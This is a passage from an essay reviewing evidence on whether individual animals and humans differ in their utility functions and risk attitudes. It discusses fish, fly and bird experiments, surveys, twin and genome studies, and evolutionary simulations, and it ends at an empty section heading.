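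Researchers have since looked for the origin of these differences earlier in life. *Born This Way* tracked 107 mollies for their first 28 days, recording their position every second for 12 hours a day, with some fish exposed to signs of a predator. It concluded that individuality is "seeded before birth" and robust to ecological stress. According to *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments*, differences in activity are already present on the first day of life, and related findings exist for fruit flies, inbred mice and clonal aphids. The fish may still change later, according to *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*.

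Bierbach and colleagues consider several possible causes. Tiny differences in temperature, smell or food could have made the fish behave slightly differently, leading to experiences that enlarged those differences. Chemical changes that alter how genes work could vary between embryos, either by accident or because mothers hedge their bets by producing varied young. Or the differences may just come from random variation in development. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these causes, so although it shows that one genotype can produce many temperaments, it doesn't show that selection favours the variety.

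Animals with the same genotype and upbringing can therefore behave differently, though they might still have the same utility function. The fish did not have to give up one thing to get another, and two fish that wanted the same things would swim different distances if one had a faster metabolism or tired sooner.

### Light and temperature preferences in fruit flies

Preference tests come closer to measuring utility, because the animal chooses where to be. In *Variability in thermal and phototactic preferences in Drosophila*, Kain, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found striking differences between individual fruit flies in the light and temperature they preferred. They then used weather and climate records to model how a fly's preferred temperature would affect its survival and reproduction. The results suggest that bet-hedging could explain the variation in preferences.

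If all the flies in a lineage sought the place that was usually best, one bad season could wipe them out, whatever their attitudes to risk, as with Brennan and Lo's nesting animals. Varied temperature preferences could prevent this, because some flies would already be somewhere cool when a hot month came.

Kain and colleagues describe the existing evidence for bet-hedging as scarce, and say that it "may" underlie the diversity they observed. Their simulation shows that the observed spread could benefit a genotype in realistic weather if preference affects survival as the model assumes. Breeding from the extremes distinguishes bet-hedging from inherited differences. If one genotype produces the whole range by chance, the offspring of two warmth-seeking flies should be as varied as those of any other pair. *Serotoninergic Modulation of Phototactic Variability Underpins a Bet-Hedging Strategy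 in Drosophila melanogaster* (Krams, Krama and colleagues, 2021) connects the variability in light preference with the signalling chemical serotonin. Selection could act on a mechanism that controls variability, but the existence of such a mechanism doesn't show that selection has favoured variety.

The fly studies provide the best evidence of different utilities among these experiments because they measure what individuals choose. They show which conditions a fly ranks highest, but not its attitude to gambles. Different rankings could also come from the same utility function. For example, if every fly prefers the same body temperature but small flies lose heat faster than large ones, small flies will choose warmer places.

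### Birds that change their attitude to risk

Animals can look cautious at one time and reckless at another without any change in their utility function. *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos* (Caraco, 1981) showed this in 84 experiments with four juncos, which are small North American birds. A junco in Caraco's aviary needed 765 millet seeds a day to maintain its weight. It ate 163 in the first 90 minutes, which left 602 for the remaining eight and a half hours. Caraco controlled whether the bird could expect to meet its requirement by withholding food for some hours and then feeding it at a controlled rate.

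In each experiment, one feeding station always gave the same number of seeds. The other gave one of two numbers with equal probability, and both stations gave the same average. The bird first made 24 visits, each with food at only one station, to learn what each provided. It then chose freely between them 25 times. Caraco counted 18 or more choices of one station as a preference.

| Energy budget | Hours without food | Seeds per hour afterwards | Seeds expected (602 needed) | Preferred constant | No preference | Preferred variable |
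|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus | 1 | 120 | 900 | 26 | 6 | 2 |
| Balanced | 2 | 90 | 585 | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Deficit | 4 | 60 | 270 | 0 | 1 | 19 |

The same individuals switched between avoiding and taking risks. Bird C chose a guaranteed four seeds over an even chance of one or seven 22 out of 25 times when it had a surplus, but took the gamble all 25 times when it had a deficit.

One function can produce both choices if its argument is the bird's total food for the day. Suppose the chance of surviving the night depends on the number of seeds $w$ that the bird has eaten above or below its requirement:

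$$V(w)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w}}$$

Suppose two birds with this function can each take either three seeds or a gamble with equal chances of yielding no seeds or six. The first bird is one seed short of its requirement, and would have an 88% chance of surviving if it took the three seeds and a 63% chance if it gambled. The second is five seeds short, and would have a 12% chance if it took the three seeds and a 37% chance if it gambled. The first bird should therefore take the three seeds and the second should gamble, although both want only to survive.

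If $s$ is a bird's state, meaning its surplus or shortfall before the choice, then its utility for $x$ more seeds is $u_s(x)=V(s+x)$. This curve flattens as $x$ grows for a bird near or above its requirement and steepens for one well below it. An investigator who ignored $s$ would fit two different utility functions to birds that share the same $V$. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* reports two such functions from an earlier experiment by Caraco and others on yellow-eyed juncos, in which the fitted function for seeds was concave when energy was plentiful and convex when it was short.

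It is doubtful that the juncos were maximising their chance of survival. A bird in deficit could expect to eat 270 seeds. Even if every choice was between three seeds and a gamble on none or six, and the bird won every gamble, it would have eaten only 540 of the 602 seeds it needed. It might have survived on its reserves, but gambling could not have made up the shortfall. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes a revised theory in which animals with a very large shortfall should be indifferent to risk, because their choice makes little difference. The juncos may have followed a simpler rule, such as "gamble when food comes too slowly", that works well when the shortfall is smaller.

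The switch has also been hard to find elsewhere. *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings* describes an extensive literature as giving the energy-budget rule only weak support. *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* found that rats avoided risky patches when the travel time between patches was short, and became indifferent to risk, but did not prefer it, when the travel time was long. The starling study links risk preference to biological age, a different kind of state, which changes over months or years instead of hours.

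Caraco's experiment shows that state alone can reverse an animal's attitude to risk, because he changed the birds' circumstances himself and the same individuals changed their choices. It doesn't show that all juncos share one utility function. With a surplus, birds C and S chose the constant food about equally often, 76% and 74% of the time. With a deficit, C chose it 8% of the time and S 23%. That gap is too large to be chance, but it doesn't necessarily mean that their utility functions differed, because Caraco set the same feeding schedule for both and S may have needed less food.

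### Lasting differences in what animals have to lose

Hunger passes within hours, so it can't explain a difference between two great tits that lasts for months, but a longer-lasting state could. *Recent models for adaptive personality differences* (Dingemanse and Wolf, 2010) distinguishes explanations based on differences in state, those based on feedback between state and behaviour, and those that involve neither. *Life-history trade-offs favour the evolution of animal personalities* (Wolf, van Doorn and Leimar, 2007) offers an explanation based on differences in state, where the state is the number of offspring an animal can still expect.

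In Wolf and colleagues' model, animals live for two years and can reproduce at the end of each. An animal that explores thoroughly in its first year has no offspring that year but is guaranteed a good feeding site in its second. One that explores superficially can reproduce in both years but gets only a poor site. Crowding reduces the yield of both kinds of site, so thorough explorers do worse as they become common, and both types persist. With their parameter values, the first-year population settles at 500 thorough explorers and 250 superficial ones.

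At that point, a thorough explorer averages no offspring in its first year and one in its second. A superficial explorer averages half an offspring in each. The lifetime totals are equal, while an animal that explores with middling care averages only about 0.96. Between the two years, each animal gets a chance to feed near a predator. Feeding there adds $b$ offspring to its second year but carries a probability $\gamma$ of death. If an animal can otherwise expect $F$ offspring, boldness pays when

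$$(1-\gamma)(F+b)>F$$

Suppose $b$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.1. A thorough explorer would expect 0.99 offspring if it feeds near the predator and 1 if it stays away, so it should stay away. A superficial explorer would expect 0.54 and 0.5, so it should feed. Both animals value offspring equally and assess the danger correctly, but the thorough explorer has twice as many expected offspring to lose.

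The same reasoning applies to fights over food, in which a loser may die. Superficial explorers in the simulations became bold towards predators and aggressive towards rivals, while thorough explorers became cautious in both situations. This explains why boldness and aggression often go together, as they do in great tits. When many genes each had a small effect on behaviour, the simulated animals varied continuously, and the correlation between boldness and aggression averaged 0.65.

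That version also shows how one inherited rule could produce many personalities. Each animal's genes set a curve that relates its boldness to how thoroughly it explores. Selection can push the whole population towards a single curve, and the animals will still behave differently because they occupy different points on it. Personalities of this kind are compatible with Tooby and Cosmides's argument that recombination favours complex machinery that everybody shares. The inherited difference in exploration doesn't require different utilities either, because an animal that valued only its lifetime number of offspring would be indifferent between the two ways of life, as in the hawk-dove game at equilibrium.

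How long such differences last depends on how risk-taking changes the animal's state. An animal with little to lose should take risks, but if it survives with extra food, it has more to lose and should become cautious. This negative feedback would make the two types more alike over a longer life. McElreath, Luttbeg and colleagues (2007), responding to Wolf's model, call for a framework that compares it with positive feedback, which preserves differences. Wolf (2009) describes several examples of positive feedback. An animal that has learned to recognise predators can feed more safely in dangerous places, so it has more reason to return to them. A stronger animal wins more food, which makes it stronger still. Wolf also cites a survey in which winning one contest almost doubled an animal's chance of winning the next, while losing cut it to less than a fifth. Through positive feedback, two animals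 with the same utility function could begin almost alike and end up with very different habits.

The evidence on trade-offs between present and future reproduction is mixed. Mouchet found that clutch size declined late in life among faster explorers but not among slower ones, as one might expect if the two groups balance present and future reproduction differently. *Animal personality in multiple stressor environments* cites one meta-analysis in which bolder animals reproduced faster and survived less well. In another, risk-taking had no overall relationship with mortality, and in the wild the animals that took more risks survived better. One possible reason is that some animals are better at getting food, and so can both take risks and live long.

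In studies that measured both internal states and behaviour, the two shared only about 5% of the lasting variation between individuals. The rest may come from unmeasured states, several states acting together or different utility functions. Applying Caraco's method to great tits already known to be fast or slow explorers could help separate these possibilities. The investigator would bring the birds to the same energy balance, teach them the same odds and offer them the same gambles in several seasons. If fast and slow birds then made the same choices, their utilities for food would probably be alike. If their choices kept differing, and also differed as predicted at other stakes, a shared utility function would be much harder to defend.

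## How much human preferences differ, and how much is inherited

Economists can measure a person's attitude to risk more directly than biologists can measure a bird's, which they have to infer from where it feeds. An economist can describe a gamble, state the odds, ask the person to choose, and ask again a few months later. Economists have done this with tens of thousands of people, while geneticists have compared the choices of twins and searched the genomes of over a million people for variants linked to risk taking. People clearly give very different answers, but it is harder to say how much of the difference lasts and how much of the lasting difference is in their utility functions.

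### A survey of 76 countries

*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) measured willingness to take risks, patience, altruism, trust, and positive and negative reciprocity (returning favours and punishing unfairness) in about 80,000 people. The samples represented the populations of 76 countries, which together hold about 90% of the world's people.

Falk and colleagues chose their survey questions by running experiments with real money and keeping the questions that best predicted what people did in them. Their risk score combines respondents' ratings of their general willingness to take risks, from 0 to 10, with a series of five choices between a sure payment and an even chance of winning a fixed sum or nothing. The interviewer raised the sure payment if respondents chose the lottery and lowered it if they refused, to estimate each person's certainty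 equivalent, the sure payment they valued as much as the lottery.

Average preferences differ between regions, but much less than the preferences of people within a country. On average, Sub-Saharan Africans scored 0.34 standard deviations above the world average for risk taking, and Western Europeans scored 0.11 below it. If scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen person from the first region would be more willing to take risks than one from the second only about 63% of the time. Differences between countries account for 9% of the variance in risk taking and 7% to 13.5% in the other traits.

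Measurement error makes the between-country shares too low. Random errors almost cancel in a country's average over 1,000 people, so nearly all the error counts as variation within countries. Falk and colleagues therefore suggest dividing the between-country share by the test-retest correlation, which is the correlation between the same people's answers on two occasions. They report typical correlations of 0.5 to 0.6 for single items like theirs, and take 0.33 as a very conservative estimate.

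| Trait | Between-country share as measured | If the retest correlation is 0.55 | If it is 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patience | 13.5% | 25% | 41% |
| Altruism | 12.3% | 22% | 37% |
| Positive reciprocity | 12.0% | 22% | 36% |
| Risk taking | 9.0% | 16% | 27% |
| Trust | 8.2% | 15% | 25% |
| Negative reciprocity | 7.0% | 13% | 21% |

Most of the variation is within countries, even in the last column. Tooby and Cosmides reported a similar pattern for human genetic variation, but this similarity isn't evidence that genes cause the differences in preferences, because upbringing and occupation also vary widely within a country.

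Some of the variation within countries must come from circumstances. Falk and colleagues scaled the sums of money to each country's median household income rather than the respondent's own income, so rich and poor respondents in the same country faced the same gamble. Like Bernoulli's rich man and pauper, they could share a utility function and still answer differently. Women scored 0.17 standard deviations lower than men for risk taking, and older people scored lower than younger ones. But country, sex, age and self-rated skill at maths together account for only 17% of the variance in risk scores. The rest mixes unmeasured circumstances, error and lasting differences in preference.

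The survey's risk and patience scores also predict behaviour beyond the answers used to calculate them. People who were more willing to take risks were more likely to smoke and to be self-employed, and patient people were more likely to save and had more education. These relationships were similar in almost all the countries. The scores therefore cannot be pure noise, although self-employment may also make people more willing to take risks.

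Comparisons between countries are less reliable than comparisons within them. Falk and colleagues used self-rated maths skill only within countries, because people in different places might interpret the scale differently. They may also interpret the scale for self-rated willingness to take risks differently, and that rating makes up just over half of the risk score. The risk scores are also relative, with a world average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They rank people by caution but are not CRRA coefficients, so they can't be used to test Heller and Nehama's prediction that coefficients run from 0 to 2.

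### Sorting people into types

A spread of scores leaves open whether people differ by degree or fall into distinct kinds. Economists have approached this with finite-mixture models, which assume that a population contains a certain number of types and estimate what each type wants and how common it is. Suppose type $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the population, and would make person $i$'s choices $C_i$ with probability $f_k(C_i)$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the person belongs to type $k$ is

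$$\tau_{ik}=\frac{\pi_k f_k(C_i)}{\sum_j \pi_j f_j(C_i)}$$

*Risk and Rationality* (Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper, 2010) fitted such a model to choices between gambles in two Swiss experiments and one Chinese one. In all three, roughly 80% of people departed markedly from weighting outcomes by their probabilities. They behaved as prospect theory describes, replacing each probability with a decision weight that is usually too high for unlikely outcomes. The other 20% behaved essentially as expected-value maximisers.

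Two people can value money identically and belong to different types here, because the types weight probabilities differently. Suppose someone has linear utility for money but gives a 10% chance a weight of 0.2 and a 90% chance a weight of 0.8. They would value a 10% chance of \$100 at \$20 and a 90% chance at \$80. An analyst who assumed expected utility would infer a CRRA coefficient of about −0.43 from the first valuation, which implies a liking for risk, and about 0.53 from the second, which implies risk aversion. The correct coefficient is zero, because the person's utility is linear. Some of the diversity in published coefficients may therefore come from fitting one functional form to everyone's choices.

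Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2019), in *The many Faces of Human Sociality*, used the same method to study how people weigh their own payoffs against other people's. They asked Swiss university students to make 117 choices between two ways of dividing money with an anonymous partner, and brought 174 of them back three months later to make the same choices again. Leaving aside the effects of kind or unkind treatment, their utility function is

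$$U=(1-w)\,\Pi_{\text{own}}+w\,\Pi_{\text{other}}$$

The weight $w$ can differ depending on whether the student has more or less money than the partner. A student with a positive $w$ would pay up to $w/(1-w)$ dollars to give the partner one more dollar. After dropping 14 students whose choices were too erratic to interpret, Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk found three types.

| Type | Share of students | Would pay to give partner \$1 when ahead | Would pay to give partner \$1 when behind |
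|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | about 40% | 86 cents | 19 cents |
| Moderately altruistic | about 50% | 15 cents | 7 cents |
| Averse to being behind | about 10% | nothing significant | would pay to take money away |

No purely selfish type appeared, although simulations showed that the method would have detected one. The moderate altruists are easy to mistake for selfish people, because they help only when helping is cheap. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk estimate that the third type would pay 78 cents to reduce a partner's payoff by \$1. That figure looks too high, because their experiment could identify weights only down to −3, and the utility function implies 75 cents at that weight.

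The types had much the same preferences three months later, and most students stayed in the same type. The types also predicted behaviour in other games almost as accurately as separate estimates for each of the 160 students, using 12 preference parameters instead of 640. Some predictions failed. For example, people who were averse to being behind should never have repaid a partner's trust, but they did when it was not too expensive.

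Both mixture studies report that nearly everyone fits clearly into one type. This is weaker evidence for distinct kinds of people than it seems, because with enough choices per person, a mixture model can sort people clearly into types even when their preferences vary smoothly. Suppose a model contains two equally common types, one choosing the generous option 70% of the time and the other 30%, while real people are spread evenly between those rates. Someone who is generous 55% of the time will typically make about 64 generous choices out of 117. The model would assign this person to the more generous type with a probability above 99.9%, even though 55% is closer to the midpoint of 50% than to either type's rate.

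The three social types summarize these students well, but other populations may have different types. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk cite Kerschbamer and Müller's study of 3,500 people in a German internet panel, in which about two-thirds disliked both being ahead of others and being behind them. None of the types among the Swiss students had that combination.

### Risk aversion inferred from insurance

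Insurance records show what people paid to avoid a risk, so there is no doubt about whether they would act as they answered. *Demography of Risk Aversion* (Halek and Eisenhauer, 2001) estimated risk aversion from the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. From one of the paper's graphs, Heller and Nehama estimated that about 80% of people had risk-aversion coefficients between 0 and 2.

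The match with their prediction is encouraging, but life insurance is an awkward test. It pays out after the buyer's death, so how much someone buys depends on whether they have dependents and how much they care about them. A childless widow who buys none may be as cautious as a father of four who buys a lot.

Halek and Eisenhauer also found that people's attitudes to pure risks, which can only bring a loss, can differ from their attitudes to speculative risks, which can also bring a gain. More educated people were more averse to pure risks but more willing to accept speculative ones. Self-employed people were more averse to pure risks than employees, but the two groups did not differ significantly over speculative risks. A single coefficient per person cannot capture differences that depend on the kind of risk.

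Insurance purchases also depend on how much risk people face, as well as their attitude to it. Suppose paying an extra \$30 a year for car insurance saves the driver \$100 on every claim. Drivers in Cohen and Einav's study of insurance deductibles (2007) made an average of 0.245 claims a year, so the extra cover would save a typical driver \$24.50 a year, and a risk-neutral one should decline it. But a risk-neutral driver who expects 0.35 claims a year should buy it, because it would save \$35 on average. In the study's sample, 18% of customers bought extra cover that cost more than it would save, on average, for someone with the average claim rate. Cohen and Einav therefore estimated risk and risk aversion jointly instead of treating every purchase as a sign of caution.

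Estimates of the typical coefficient of relative risk aversion vary widely between methods. Healthcare Economist's *What would you prefer* (2022), a blog post on a review by Outreville, reports similar figures from surveys and game shows, but much higher ones from financial choices and insurance purchases. Eisenhauer and Ventura's survey of Italian households, summarised by Healthcare Economist (2007), put the coefficient between 7.18 and 8.59. Someone with a coefficient of 7.18 would value the even gamble on 4 or 0.25 at 0.28, barely above its worse outcome.

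Part of the disagreement comes from arithmetic. Relative risk aversion equals absolute risk aversion, which choices about small sums reveal more directly, multiplied by wealth or income:

$$R(w)=w\,A(w)$$

Someone whose choices imply $A=0.0001$ per dollar has a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 1 if the analyst takes their wealth to be \$10,000, and 10 if the analyst includes their house and pension and takes it to be \$100,000. A claim that people's coefficients lie between 0 and 2 therefore means little until the analyst says what counts as wealth.

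One person's curvature may also differ between kinds of choices. In *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited*, Kimball, Reck and colleagues (2024) used hypothetical choices to estimate how quickly the value of extra consumption falls when people compare risky outcomes, different dates, their own consumption with other people's, and poor families with rich ones. After correcting for response errors, the researchers found median curvatures from 0.6 to 13.2. The simplest economic models use one coefficient for both risk and timing, so they can't describe a person whose curvatures for the two differ.

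### Tasks that disagree

If caution were a fixed feature of a person's utility function, the most cautious people in one task should be among the most cautious in others. Pedroni, Frey and colleagues tested this in *The risk elicitation puzzle* (2017) by giving 1,507 people six behavioural tasks. Some tasks offered lotteries with stated odds, while in another people earned money by inflating a virtual balloon that could burst at any moment. People's risk preferences were inconsistent across the tasks, whether compared by absolute level, rank order or fitted prospect-theory parameters. Pedroni and colleagues suggest that people may construct a preference when asked for one, instead of consulting one they already have.

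Self-reports performed better than behavioural tasks in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017), which used 39 measures of risk taking. The self-reports correlated only weakly with the tasks, but well enough with one another to reveal a general factor. That factor also covered risky activities such as smoking, and it was highly stable in 109 people who repeated the measures six months later.

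Measures of risk preference may agree poorly partly because some tasks do not isolate utility. People who inflate a balloon do not know when it will burst, so those who stop early may be more cautious or just more pessimistic. A lottery with stated odds removes that difference in beliefs. People may therefore have stable attitudes to known risks even if their scores on such tasks agree poorly, but the poor agreement is a good reason not to treat someone's score on any one task as their utility function.

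### Correcting for error

Random error lowers the correlation between two measures even if the traits behind them are closely related:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2}$$

Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two measures, meaning the share of each one's variance that is not error. If the traits correlate at 0.7 and the measures have reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, the observed correlation is only about 0.31.

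In *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019) corrected for measurement error by measuring each trait twice. If the errors in the two answers are independent, whatever the answers have in common comes from the trait, so an analyst can use one to correct for noise in the other. When they applied the method to students at the California Institute of Technology, the correlations between different measures of risk attitudes rose substantially.

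Gillen and colleagues also show that measurement error can make people seem to have an extra preference. Earlier experiments had found that men entered competitions more often than women did, even after controlling for confidence and attitudes to risk, which suggested that men had a stronger taste for competition itself. But controlling for a trait that is measured with error removes only part of its influence. When Gillen and colleagues controlled for risk attitudes and overconfidence more accurately, the remaining gap largely disappeared.

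Correlations can remain low even after correction for measurement error. If two tasks with reliabilities of 0.5 correlate at 0.1, the corrected correlation is only 0.2. The correction fails if both answers contain the same mistake, for example because someone misunderstood the instructions throughout.

Country averages are a useful check because they contain almost no random error. Falk and colleagues compared their risk scores with a World Values Survey question about how important adventure and risk-taking are to the respondent, and found a correlation of 0.32 across 47 countries. For patience, the correlation with a World Values Survey question about teaching children thrift was only 0.09. Random error can hardly explain correlations this low, so the questions must be measuring different things.

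### Answers that drift

People's attitudes to risk also change as they age. *Lifecycle Patterns in the Socioeconomic Gradient of Risk Preferences* (2015) uses German survey data to separate the effects of age from those of generation. Self-reported risk tolerance falls by half a standard deviation between late adolescence and age 40. It then levels off for most groups but keeps falling for the most disadvantaged, and by age 65 the gap between social groups reaches half a standard deviation.

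A fall that everyone shares would not reduce the differences between people of the same age. The later divergence matters more because it suggests that lasting hardship makes people more cautious. Stigler and Becker could say that the poor have kept the same tastes but face different opportunities.

Sahm (2012), in *How Much Does Risk Tolerance Change?*, followed about 12,000 respondents in the Health and Retirement Study from 1992 to 2002, using their answers to questions about hypothetical gambles over their lifetime income. Risk tolerance varied with age and the state of the economy, but persistent differences between individuals accounted for over 70% of the systematic variation. This figure leaves out the random component of people's answers, so a single answer is a much poorer guide to someone's lasting attitude than the 70% might suggest. Sahm studied adults in later life over ten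 years, so the result does not show that people keep the same attitudes from youth to old age.

### What twins show

Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings and genes simply add their effects, the heritability of a trait is

$$h^2=2\,(r_{\text{identical}}-r_{\text{fraternal}})$$

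where each $r$ is the correlation between the members of a pair. If identical twins correlate at 0.2 and fraternal twins at 0.1, for instance, heritability is 20%.

Cesarini, Dawes and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic Variation in Preferences for Giving and Risk Taking*, had Swedish twins make choices about giving and risk in an experiment. They estimated that genetic differences explain about 20% of the variation between people in giving and about 20% in attitudes to risk. Anokhin and colleagues (2011), in *Heritability of delay discounting in adolescence*, measured patience by offering young twins a choice between less money now and more money later. They estimated a heritability of 30% at age 12 and 51% at age 14.

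Measurement error also affects these figures, because it makes both identical and fraternal twins look less alike and so counts as non-genetic variation. Suppose half of the variance in a measure of risk aversion is noise and 20% is genetic. The remaining 30% is lasting differences that genes do not explain, so the heritability of the lasting trait is 40% (20% out of 50%).

These estimates are evidence against the simplest version of bet-hedging, under which identical twins would be no more alike than strangers. But much of the lasting, non-genetic 30% in the example could come from chance in development, which seems to make genetically identical fish behave differently. A population could contain both genetic variation and variation from chance in development.

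The estimates depend on the assumptions behind the formula. If parents and friends treat identical twins more alike, and this affects their attitudes to risk, the formula counts the resulting similarity as genetic. The formula is also wrong if genetic variants have an effect only in certain combinations, which identical twins always share and fraternal twins seldom do. With correlations of 0.2 for identical twins and 0.05 for fraternal twins, it gives a heritability of 30%, which is impossible because identical twins have the same genes and correlate at only 0.2.

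### What genomes show

In genome-wide association studies, researchers look for individual variants related to a trait by testing millions of places in the genome, one at a time. Because they run so many tests, they accept a result only if chance would produce it less than once in 20 million tests.

*Genome-wide association analyses of risk tolerance and risky behaviors* (Karlsson Linnér et al., 2019) reports a study of over a million people, most of whom had answered a simple question about whether they took risks or felt comfortable taking them. The study found 99 regions of the genome associated with general risk tolerance. No single variant accounted for more than about 0.02% of the variation. A study needs about 150,000 people to have an even chance of detecting a variant of that size, so earlier studies of a few thousand people were very unlikely to find one. The 2019 study found no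 particular support for the genes that such small studies had favoured, including those related to dopamine.

All the common variants together accounted for about 5% of the variation in risk tolerance, compared with the 20% that Cesarini and colleagues estimated from twins. A score that added up people's variants, each weighted by its estimated effect, predicted about 1.6% of the variation. Patience shows a similar gap. In a study of 23,217 adults, Sanchez-Roige and colleagues (2018) estimated that common variants accounted for 12% of the variation in how steeply people discount delayed rewards, well below both of Anokhin's figures.

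The score predicts less than 5% because researchers must estimate thousands of tiny effects, and the errors in those estimates add up. Larger samples will bring it closer to 5%. The gap between 5% and 20% has other causes. The usual genetic tests mostly miss rare variants, which twins share, because common variants predict rare ones poorly. A single yes-or-no question about risk is also a cruder measure than a series of choices, and when researchers pool answers to differently worded questions, they lose any genetic influence that is specific to one of them. Finally, the twin estimates may be too high for the reasons above.

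Genome-wide estimates can also be too high. Parents pass on their genes and shape their children's surroundings, so a variant that makes parents cautious may be associated with caution in their children without acting in the children's own brains. Comparing siblings helps to remove this effect, because chance determines which of a parent's two copies of a gene each child receives.

The pattern of many tiny genetic effects supports Tooby and Cosmides's expectation that people inherit differences of degree rather than alternative designs. It shows no sign of a genetic switch between bold and cautious types. If the three types of Swiss student reflect genes at all, they are probably parts of a continuous range.

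### Variation that selection fails to remove

Heritable differences in risk aversion do not have to be useful. Mutation constantly introduces new variants, and selection takes time to remove the harmful ones. If a harmful variant arises at rate $\mu$ per generation and each copy reduces its carrier's reproduction by a fraction $s$, its frequency settles where new copies replace those that selection removes:

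$$q\approx\frac{\mu}{s}$$

With a mutation rate of one in 100,000 and a disadvantage of 0.1%, a harmful variant has a frequency of 1%. If 1,000 genes can carry such variants and everyone has two copies of each gene, people will carry about 20 on average, and most will have between 11 and 29. The population stays varied even though each variant is slightly harmful, a state geneticists call mutation-selection balance.

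The same thing happens if selection favours a particular level of a trait, such as a CRRA coefficient of 1. Suppose fitness falls with distance $d$ from the best level in proportion to $e^{-d^2/2V}$, so that a larger $V$ means weaker selection. When new mutations have fairly large effects, an approximation by Turelli (1984) gives the genetic variance that persists as

$$V_G\approx 4n\mu V$$

where $n$ is the number of genes that affect the trait. Let the non-genetic variance be 1, and take 1,000 genes and a mutation rate of one in 100,000 again. If someone two units from the best level has about 10% fewer offspring ($V=20$), the genetic variance is 0.8 and the heritability 44%. If the same person has a third fewer ($V=5$), heritability is still 17%, close to the figure from Swedish twins.

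The gene number and mutation rate are only illustrative, but the calculation weakens Tooby and Cosmides's inference that a highly heritable trait has usually had little adaptive importance. That inference works for leg number, where few mutations produce a viable alternative. But when thousands of genes influence a trait, mutations affect it much more often, and selection may never remove them all. So there can be a single best utility function, as in Robson and Samuelson's argument, even if hardly anyone in the population has exactly that function.

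The frequency of genetic variants can also help distinguish mutation-selection balance from the strategic explanations. Variants that do better when rare should often be held at a substantial frequency, while variants that selection is always removing should usually stay rare. *Maintenance of genetic variation in human personality* (Verweij et al., 2012) tested this with four dimensions of temperament, including novelty seeking, in more than 8,000 people. Common variants accounted for only 7.2% of the variation on average, compared with about 30% for all genetic influences in twin and family studies. People whose parents were more closely related also tended to have less socially desirable scores on three of the four dimensions. This would be expected if mutation had supplied much of the variation, because inbreeding exposes harmful recessive variants.

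The low share for risk tolerance in Karlsson Linnér's study fits the same explanation, but a crude question would also produce a low share. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could sequence the whole genomes of a large group of people who had made the same risky choices on several occasions, which would reveal the rare variants. If rare variants accounted for most of the missing heritability, mutation would be a likelier source of inherited differences in risk aversion than any advantage in being unusual.

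## Populations evolved or trained in simulation

Researchers who study people or great tits have to infer preferences from noisy choices. Researchers who use simulations can write each agent's utility function or read it from the program, and they can rerun the simulation from a different starting point. But they also choose which utility functions are possible, what counts as success and how types disappear, and these choices can determine in advance whether the utility functions stay diverse.

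### Fifteen ways of valuing a gamble

Pulcu (2017), in *Evolution of value-based decision-making preferences in the population*, made 15 types of agent compete for resources. Each agent values a gamble that pays $m$ with probability $p$ at

$$m^a\,w(p)$$

The exponent $a$ is one minus the CRRA coefficient, so it is below 1 for risk-averse agents, 1 for risk-neutral agents and above 1 for risk-seeking agents. The decision weight $w(p)$ either equals the probability $p$ or distorts it in one of four ways. Combining the three risk attitudes with the five weightings gives 15 types, and each type began with 3,000 of the 45,000 agents.

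Pulcu ran 10,000 sequences of 100 generations. In each generation, all the agents choose between the same two gambles, following the logit model with consistency $\beta$. An agent's success depends on the average payoff of the gambles it tends to choose, so luck averages out, as it does for Robson's idiosyncratic risks. No agent can do better than one that always chooses the gamble with the higher average payoff. If choices are noise-free, the risk-neutral type with unbiased probabilities does best.

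The outcome is less clear when choices are noisy. At $\beta=0.55$, where competition was closest, the risk-neutral, unbiased type won 49.79% of runs and the risk-seeking, unbiased type won 48.23%. Two other risk-seeking types won 48 runs between them, and every risk-averse type died out. Noisier choice favoured the risk seekers, and more consistent choice favoured the risk-neutral type. Pulcu concludes that risk neutrality with unbiased probabilities cannot be evolutionarily stable on its own, because its success depends on the level of noise and on which types it competes with. In a larger contest between 480 types, the most successful type had an exponent of 1.5, the highest that Pulcu allowed, and gave probabilities too little weight.

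Much of the risk seekers' success comes from the way noise enters the model. A higher exponent enlarges the differences in utility between options, which in a logit model has the same effect as reducing noise. Suppose agents choose between an 80% chance of 40, worth 32 on average, and a 50% chance of 60, worth 30. At $\beta=0.55$, a risk-neutral agent picks the better gamble 75% of the time, and the best of the 480 types picks it 92% of the time. That type's decision weights are roughly $p^{1.5}$, and since $m^{1.5}p^{1.5}=(mp)^{1.5}$, it ranks gambles almost exactly as a risk-neutral agent does. It therefore behaves more like a risk-neutral agent that makes fewer mistakes than like an agent that likes risk. A risk seeker with unbiased probabilities would nearly always choose the worse gamble in this example, but it also makes fewer mistakes than a risk-neutral agent when the gamble with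 the larger prize has the higher average.

Pulcu's rules also leave little room for variety. There is no mutation, so a type that dies out never returns. A type's competitive strength is its members' average payoff $f$ multiplied by their number $N$, which means that type A grows at type B's expense whenever

$$f_AN_A>f_BN_B$$

A small early lead can therefore keep growing. Once a type made up 99% of the population, a rare rival could gain on it only by earning more than 99 times as much per member. Almost any type, including the risk-neutral one, would resist rare mutants under this rule, so the simulation shows which type wins from an equal start but is not really a test of evolutionary stability. In the hawk-dove game, by contrast, each type does better when it is rare.

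Pulcu ran the larger contest for 3,000 generations, and two risk-seeking types remained. These could be the same type under two labels, because the formulas for the 480 types generate each one twice. They use both $\alpha$ and $3-\alpha$ as the weighting parameter, and $\alpha$ takes evenly spaced values from 0 to 3. However, Pulcu reports that other runs separated the best type from the second best.

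### Rewards that evolve

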